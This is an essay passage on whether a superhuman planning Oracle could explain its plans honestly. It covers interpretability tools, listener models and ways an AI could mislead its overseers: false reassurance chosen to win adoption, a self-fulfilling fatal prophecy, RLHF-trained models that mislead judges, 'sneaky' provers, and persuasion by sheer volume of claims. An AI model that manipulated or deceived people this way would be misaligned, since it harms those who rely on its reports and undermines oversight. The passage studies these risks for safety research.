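The human simulator does well because people supply the answers. Schut and colleagues avoided this by deriving their concepts from AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play, so their method had no human judgement to imitate. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects their work to the researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods which find concepts without human labels should keep working on superhuman systems, and could solve the problem of latent knowledge in typical cases, even if not in the worst case.

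But the concepts have no labels, so somebody still has to find out what each one is. The grandmasters could do this by playing through examples. A hospital director can't replay a year of her hospital thirty times with different schedules, so she would need the concepts explained in sentences.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have recently built tools that produce such sentences. The decoder of Choi and colleagues, which read a chatbot's activations and answered questions about its user, is an example of an approach called LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the idea to questions on any subject. (These oracles read activations and don't make plans.)

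To train an activation oracle, developers run the original model on a text, record its activations and insert them into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words. The oracle then answers a question whose answer the developers know. Some questions come from a set of conversations about activations, and others are simple classifications. The largest source of questions needs no human answers, because the oracle predicts which words came before or after the recorded activations.

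It is hard to tell whether an oracle that answers well is reading the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading and then answer from the text alone. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and silently settles on the wrong diagnosis. An oracle that recovered the notes might report the right diagnosis instead, because a competent reader would reach it. This oracle is much like the human simulator, except that it works from the patient's notes rather than the video. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also reports that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

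A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, gets round the need for known answers. It consists of two networks. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to recover the activation. Training rewards them for

$$\cos\big(\text{reconstructor}(\text{verbalizer}(h)),\; h\big)$$

which is 1 when the recovered activation points in the same direction as the original and 0 when the two are unrelated. Nobody has to know what the activation means, so the method could in principle work for a planner whose thoughts no person understands.

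The verbalizer's descriptions are still shaped by an audience, though that audience is another network rather than a person. Training selects the descriptions by their effect on the reconstructor, much as White and colleagues trained their small speaker on the reactions of a frozen listener. If the two networks came to use "blue Tuesday" for some alien regularity, the reconstructor could recover the activation perfectly even though a person would learn nothing from the phrase.

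The description can also be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the method's inventors warned that the training does not force the descriptions to be faithful, but that people still use the reconstruction score as the main test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recover the activation. If a description of a hospital planner's state mentions an idle laboratory and a nurse on leave, the reconstructor may recover the state from the mention of the laboratory alone, so the detail about the nurse could be false.

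*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a second model pick the true description of an activation from among alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the model picked the true description in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four false claims, it picked correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For someone deciding whether to adopt a plan, missing a false claim is much worse than confusing one activation with another, because she already knows which plan she is reading about and needs to know whether each claim about it is true.

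Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do, but also contain more unsupported details and are less well written. They attribute these problems partly to asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. "The wait will be half an hour" and "there will be no wait or an hour's wait, with equal chances" lead to the same best guess, although they describe very different expectations. Their alternative trains the verbalizer to convey the whole range of activations that would fit its description.

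Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test the tools on tasks an auditor would give them, such as revealing something a model knows, noticing that a hint has misled it, and detecting when it makes something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but long training made the tools worse on some of them. Giving the tools activations from several layers and positions also improved results and reduced false claims. An auditor can use a tool like this to find leads and then check them in other ways, but there is no good reason yet to accept its sentences as an Oracle's explanation.

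All of these results come from language models, which are an easy case because their activations are full of things people write about. The tools do carry over to closely related models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model still works with little loss after light further training of that model. But something like AlphaZero differs from a language model much more than that.

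### How much of the processing words can reach

It isn't obvious how much of even a language model's processing can be put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, approaches this question by examining which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The researchers call their tool the Jacobian lens. They nudge the activations at some layer, calculate how this would change the final layer, and average the result over a thousand prompts. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, the average is

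$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally disposed to produce, whatever the current prompt requires. The procedure involves no prediction about who will read the list, so it displays activations the same way for every reader.

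When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. So the lens often shows a step that the model is using, which a reconstruction score can't establish.

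At any moment, about 25 of these word-like directions are meaningfully active, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers isolated the model's representation of a single concept, about 93% of it lay outside these directions.

Variation is a poor measure of importance, so this does not mean that 90% of the thinking is hidden. In another experiment, on reasoning with hidden middle steps, the answer depended mostly on the small, word-like part of a concept. Exchanging only that part changed the answer 61% of the time. Exchanging the much larger remainder changed it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the word-like part from changing in response.

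Other processing bypasses it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a similar test, the model broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although it could give the number when asked. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the brain circuits that adjust a person's posture while she reads.

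A planning Oracle built on a language model might therefore be able to report some steps, like the spider, but not the large amount of skilled processing they depend on. Similarly, a move may look wrong to a grandmaster who can't say why. The reportable steps would be useful to the hospital director, but if the schedule is good because of a pattern the Oracle exploits automatically, the lens may show her only "laboratory" and "Tuesday".

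The lens also can't show whether a model has concepts that people lack. It finds only directions that correspond to single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so everything it finds already has a name. The researchers acknowledge that it misses many concepts that take several words to express. A concept with no name in any language would be even harder to detect.

### Would a superhuman planner share our concepts?

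Translation would be much easier if capable systems tended to arrive at the same concepts. Some researchers expect this, an idea often called the natural abstraction hypothesis. They argue that the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. A planner could not track every atom in a hospital, but it could predict a great deal by tracking patients and beds, so any good planner should end up with concepts like these. Yudkowsky's picture of AIXI is the opposite extreme, because AIXI's hypotheses need not have any human counterpart.

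Language models are weak evidence for convergence on human concepts because they learned from people. AlphaZero is better evidence, since its training didn't reward it for resembling a human player, and it still learned the concept of king safety and valued a queen at about nine pawns. However, McGrath and colleagues tested it on positions from human games. People developed their chess concepts to deal with such positions, so the overlap could be smaller in the strange positions AlphaZero reaches on its own.

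Different training runs of AlphaZero also sometimes differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, one run gave a particular reply a probability of 92.8%, and another gave it 5.5%. This probably isn't strong evidence against convergence, because human experts consider that reply and its main rival about equally good, and players who share every concept can still have different habits when choosing between equally good moves.

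Schut and colleagues roughly measured how far AlphaZero goes beyond people by counting the independent directions needed to describe its network's activations on human games and on its own games. In the layer where they found many of their concepts, they counted 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, a difference of about 5%. If directions are a fair proxy for concepts, AlphaZero's play involves only slightly more concepts than human play. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because they ran the human games through AlphaZero's network, which can't represent a human idea that AlphaZero never learned.

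The new concepts also seem to be mostly combinations of familiar ones. Every grandmaster knows about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but AlphaZero surprised them by combining such ideas in ways that went against principles they had followed all their lives. These concepts are quite unlike AIXI's million-bit printouts, which suggests that much of a superhuman plan could be translated in the ordinary sense. The part that couldn't be translated might be small but contain most of what makes the plan better than a human one.

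Translation is probably easier in chess than it would be elsewhere. AlphaZero and the grandmasters who learned from it use the same board and pieces, and anyone who doubts an idea can play it out. A planner that designs proteins or runs an economy could divide the world into categories that don't match ours, because there would be no shared board to keep them aligned. People would then have to learn its concepts from examples, as the grandmasters did, and whoever chose the examples would need a way to check what the learners had understood.

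## Is it dangerous for an Oracle to reason about what people understand?

Choosing examples for a learner and checking what she understood from them both require a model of what she knows. If Yudkowsky was right, a planning Oracle likewise needs a listener model for people to understand it. That model could also help the Oracle mislead them, so the model's safety depends heavily on the score the Oracle uses to choose its words.

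### One listener model, three scores

Suppose the Oracle's best schedule for the hospital would cut the average wait by a third. Nurses would work more weekends, and in a bad winter the laboratory might fall behind. The Oracle is choosing between three statements to the director. Statement A includes all of this, with the odds. Statement B includes the shorter waits and the weekends but leaves out the risk to the laboratory. In Statement C, the Oracle falsely assures her that nobody will be worse off.

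The Oracle's listener model predicts how she would respond to each one. The numbers here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Statement | Accuracy of her beliefs | Her approval of the report | Chance that she adopts the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full and accurate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B: simplified | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C: false reassurance | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

An Oracle picks A if it scores statements by accuracy, B if it scores them by approval, and C if it scores them by adoption. All nine numbers come from the same listener model, and only the score $V$ differs. Without the model, the Oracle couldn't identify either C as the statement most likely to win her over or A as the most informative one.

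Mixing the scores helps only if accuracy gets enough weight. If accuracy has weight $w$ and adoption has weight $1-w$, the totals are $0.3 + 0.6w$ for A, $0.6 + 0.1w$ for B and $0.95 - 0.75w$ for C. With equal weights, B wins. A wins only if accuracy gets more than 60% of the weight, and if accuracy gets less than about 41%, the Oracle chooses C, the false reassurance.

Developers can also reward adoption without meaning to. Suppose they reward the Oracle for how much waiting times fall over the following year. A schedule gets no reward if the director rejects it, so they are rewarding reports that get her to say yes as well as good schedules.

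### When a statement changes the facts

Accuracy looks safe in this example because the schedule has the same effects whichever report describes it. But a statement can change the facts it describes. A commenter, Viliam_Bur, gave an example in 2012 that Yudkowsky simplified in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A patient asks an Oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The Oracle answers that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

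The earlier formula for an explaining machine compared the reader's beliefs with a world $w$ that did not depend on the message. In Bur's example it does, so the Oracle is minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b(m) - w(m))^2\big]$$

and it can do this either by bringing the belief closer to the facts or by bringing the facts closer to the belief. Say the patient really has a 60% chance of recovery. If the Oracle tells him so and he believes it, his expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$, because nobody yet knows which way it will go. The fatal prophecy brings the error almost to zero. An Oracle that cared only about the accuracy of his beliefs would choose it.

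Yudkowsky thought the alternatives could also go wrong. An Oracle that scores statements by how good the outcome is might tell the patient something false because believing it would lead him to do the right thing. If it scores them by how happy he is, it has a reason to talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky claimed only that "just make suggestions" is not yet a safe design, not that any of these failures was certain.

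### Who decides what a good summary is?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, made a more general argument in *Tools versus agents*. A superintelligent tool's best plan for preventing suffering would probably look like a list of algorithms to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send, not like "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". People could judge the plan only from the tool's summary, so the tool would need criteria for a good summary.

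If a summary counts as good when people in the future will agree that it was, a plan that kills everyone but is summarised as a cure for everyone might do well, depending on how the programmers define "agree". A plan to rewire people's minds until they agree might also do well. Programmers could try to define a good summary without mentioning anyone's reaction, but Armstrong expected them to forget something, such as the importance of human autonomy, which the tool would then sacrifice. He concluded that the summary criteria play the same role as the utility function in an agent. The programmers still have to specify what people value, although calling the output a "summary" makes this harder to notice.

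People also can't easily use the tool to find better criteria, because they can't say which of several summaries is best without knowing the plan. They could train the tool on small problems where they do know the plan, and make spot checks later, but Armstrong didn't think this offered much security for plans that would affect the whole future.

Some commenters replied that he had misdescribed the tool. It isn't trying to make the world score well by producing output. It works out which plans would score well and reports them. Asked for a sturdy bridge, it ranks designs by how well each bridge would stand. Armstrong's version ranks possible lists of designs by whether a sturdy bridge will exist after the engineers have read the list. We can write the two searches as

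$$\arg\max_a \, U(\text{world if people carry out } a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_m \, U(\text{world after people read } m)$$

Only the search over $m$ gives the system a reason to write seductively.

This reply seems right about how the tool chooses a plan, and it answers much of Armstrong's case. But people carry out most plans over months, and they can stop partway. Armstrong imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul and then Beatrice. People would soon abandon it, so a tool that predicts this gives the plan a low score. The high-scoring plans are those that people won't want to stop or won't be able to stop. Programmers could have the tool assume that people follow every plan to the end, but its predictions would then be less realistic. The reply also leaves open how the tool should describe the plan it chooses. A blueprint may be enough for a bridge, but if a plan needs a summary,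 someone still has to supply the criteria for summarizing it.

### Keeping the Oracle ignorant of people

If a listener model is so easy to misuse, perhaps an Oracle shouldn't have one. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested an extreme version, a mathematical Oracle that has information only about some axioms, the statement it has to prove or disprove, its own code and the idealised computer it runs on. Its programmers reset it after every problem. It could be extremely intelligent and still have no concept of people. Someone replied that it would become more useful as its programmers gave it more information. It could solve engineering problems if they gave it the laws of physics but no facts about Earth. Detailed facts about human beings would let it do far more, but could also make it very dangerous.

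In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant called for more work on powerful systems that don't model people, partly because people could check those systems' work more reliably. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and people try it on imaginary cities first and like the results. If the system didn't use a model of human judgement, their approval is fairly independent evidence that the designs are good. If it did, it may have found designs that merely look good to people, and the test wouldn't reveal this because it relies on human judgement too. The hospital director has the same problem when she reads a persuasive report.

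Yudkowsky proposed something similar on Arbital, a "behaviorist genie", which is an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. He thought this might reduce several dangers, including the AI manipulating its programmers, and still leave it very good with material objects and technology. He also called it a severe restriction, because it rules out many obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want.

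The obvious reply is that an Oracle without knowledge of people can't tell which consequences matter to them. It would overwrite everyone's music without mentioning it, unless its programmers had listed music as something to report. A hospital planner without knowledge of patients and nurses would have trouble even finding a good schedule.

So the proposal suits some jobs much better than others. People could ask an ignorant Oracle for a stronger alloy, then make and test it without needing to understand much about how the Oracle found it. The proposal suits the original planning Oracle badly, because that machine was supposed to plan anything and explain its plans to the people they would affect. And developers can't build an ignorant Oracle from a language model, which has learned about people from nearly everything it was trained on.

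### A forecast that earns its reward only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a different approach. Their counterfactual Oracle can know as much about people as it likes, but it gains nothing by influencing them. It works like this:

1. People ask about some quantity $F$ that a machine can measure later, such as the hospital's average waiting time next March.
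2. The Oracle produces an answer $o$.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the answer. It does so only rarely.
4. If there is no erasure, the Oracle receives no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until March, measures $F$, and rewards the Oracle for being close.

The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

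where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule such as $-(F-o)^2$, which on average is highest when the Oracle gives its honest expectation. Since only unread answers earn anything, the best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads it. Asked about Bur's patient, the Oracle would give him a 60% chance of recovery, because a prophecy that he never hears can't make him despair.

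Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody read the prediction, but when people read it, their reactions changed the profit to 70% of that value plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would earn 6 with nobody reading the prediction, the counterfactual Oracle learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people read this. An Oracle rewarded for being right when people read its prediction would announce 10.5, and the company would earn 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle has no incentive to influence profits in this way, but the same training makes its predictions wrong when people read them.

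This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent the harm, which would make the prediction false. It also describes a variant where the erasures happen only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

The original design has practical limits. A question about a medical treatment gets a useful answer only if someone actually gives the treatment when an erasure happens. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle could anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people read the second Oracle's answer.

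A counterfactual Oracle also isn't much help with explanation. It is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so the reward can't depend on whether a reader understood it. This removes the incentive to be clear along with the incentive to manipulate. The director could use such an Oracle to forecast her waiting times, but it would have no incentive to explain why they will fall. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which limits the Oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe, allows even less explanation.

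### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), tries to remove the incentive during training. The fullest argument for it is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The central component, called the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement $y$ is in a context $x$, given a fixed collection of data $D$:

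$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

Training moves these estimates towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Nothing that happens after someone reads an answer feeds back into training. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training, and they call the resulting Predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its answers. It may still have an excellent listener model. If asked what the director would believe after reading Statement C, it should answer that she would be badly misled.

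The data need special treatment because a system that learns to imitate people may pick up their goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether that is true.

A guardrail then compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of staying silent. If $p_1$ is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of some specified harm after release, and $p_0$ is the chance without it, the system withholds the answer when

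$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

For example, if releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the left side is about 2.3. With $\alpha$ set to 1, nobody would see that answer.

The system can also produce a kind of explanation. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. People can see these statements along with the answer, like the sketch of a proof. The Explainer proposes them because they help with the prediction, so they could be readable without being written for a reader, as in Yudkowsky's first exception. But a statement that improves a forecast of waiting times may still mean nothing to the director.

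A programmer who wants a report she can follow could write an outer program that drafts several reports, uses the Predictor to estimate what she would believe after reading each, and keeps the one that would leave her best informed. This would again be consequentialist reasoning about a reader, but the score $V$ would be in code that people can inspect, which is a real improvement over a score hidden in a neural network. However, anyone with access to the code could make $V$ reward adoption instead of accuracy, and the Predictor's answers would still be honest. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agent, and their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

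Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never directly rewards this coordination. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare before training. The safety guarantee is also limited to what the data can reveal, so an honest Predictor could miss a hazard that nothing in the data points to. The plan also requires a system that converts ordinary text into the special form, and they specify what this system must do but not how to build it. *AI Safety* supports the approach but regards it as one layer of protection, which needs checks on the whole system around it.

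### Training on approval

Developers train today's chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. This is closer to scoring by approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how this training affects people's judgement. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded the answers using a model that had learned to predict people's judgements. They rewarded the programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because people who check programs tend to try only a few easy cases.

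Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges accepted many more wrong outputs after the training:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
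| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

This result was influential, but later work has weakened it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems in the original code. The code cut off the stories so early that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Even with the stories cut short, the newer model no longer gained reward at the expense of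 accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people. But Wen and colleagues' numbers probably overstate how much this happens when both the model and its judge have the information they need.

The director would rate an Oracle's reports without being able to see most of what they were based on, much like the reward model that wasn't given the story. The comparison isn't exact, because the Oracle would know the answer and the language model usually couldn't. The Oracle could therefore earn approval by telling the truth, but only where the director could recognise it as true.

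### Training answers that a weaker judge can check

A developer could instead reward answers that hold up when checked. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to mathematical problems were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. Repeated rounds made the verifier harder to fool. Over those rounds, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's.

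The prover, trained to be clear as well as correct, solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by first training a solver to get the right answer, then freezing it and training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. In their tests, on grade-school mathematics with small models, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions were 56.9% right. A prover trained in roughly the earlier way got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score.

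This is close to the translator that Yudkowsky mentioned, except that it is trained on the reactions of a reader, the verifier. Kim and Lee also use "faithful" in a narrow sense: the translation ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. The translator could still write a neat argument unrelated to how the solver reached that answer. When the solver is wrong, even the faithful translator has to make a wrong answer convincing, and the verifier is the only check on it. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

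A clear argument that passes verification may be enough for a mathematical problem. Hospital schedules are harder because training the verifier takes thousands of problems with known answers, and nobody has those for superhuman plans.

### How persuasive machines already are

Some experiments show what current AI systems can do when instructed to persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026). In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

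| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

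The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it said more. It wrote about 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

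Keeping an Oracle ignorant of minds might not stop it from being persuasive, because today's systems may not depend on detailed knowledge of the reader to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better, while a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found that tailoring made little difference and that factual richness mattered more. If the second finding holds for an Oracle, one that knew little about the director could still persuade her by overwhelming her with claims, and limiting the length and speed of its reports might protect her more than banning it from modelling her. But a far more capable planner might benefit much more from a model of its listener, and no experiment has tested such a planner.

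Checking each claim for truth wouldn't be enough either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims scored above the threshold for accuracy, so it persuaded people mostly with the truth. Similarly, the information Statement B gives the director is all true, but it leaves out the laboratory. In the same study, though, telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive.

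The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found also faded. When they asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. That is less reassuring about an Oracle than about elections months away, because an Oracle needs to persuade the director only until she signs. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a director with her own experts and several weeks to decide should be harder to sway.

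People judge advice better when they find out whether earlier advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback accepted an assistant's answer 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for something false. In a version with written hints instead of conversations, feedback cut people's reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%. A director who asks for a new timetable every week could learn this way how far to trust her Oracle. If she asks it once for a plan to rebuild the hospital, she won't get feedback until the work is finished.
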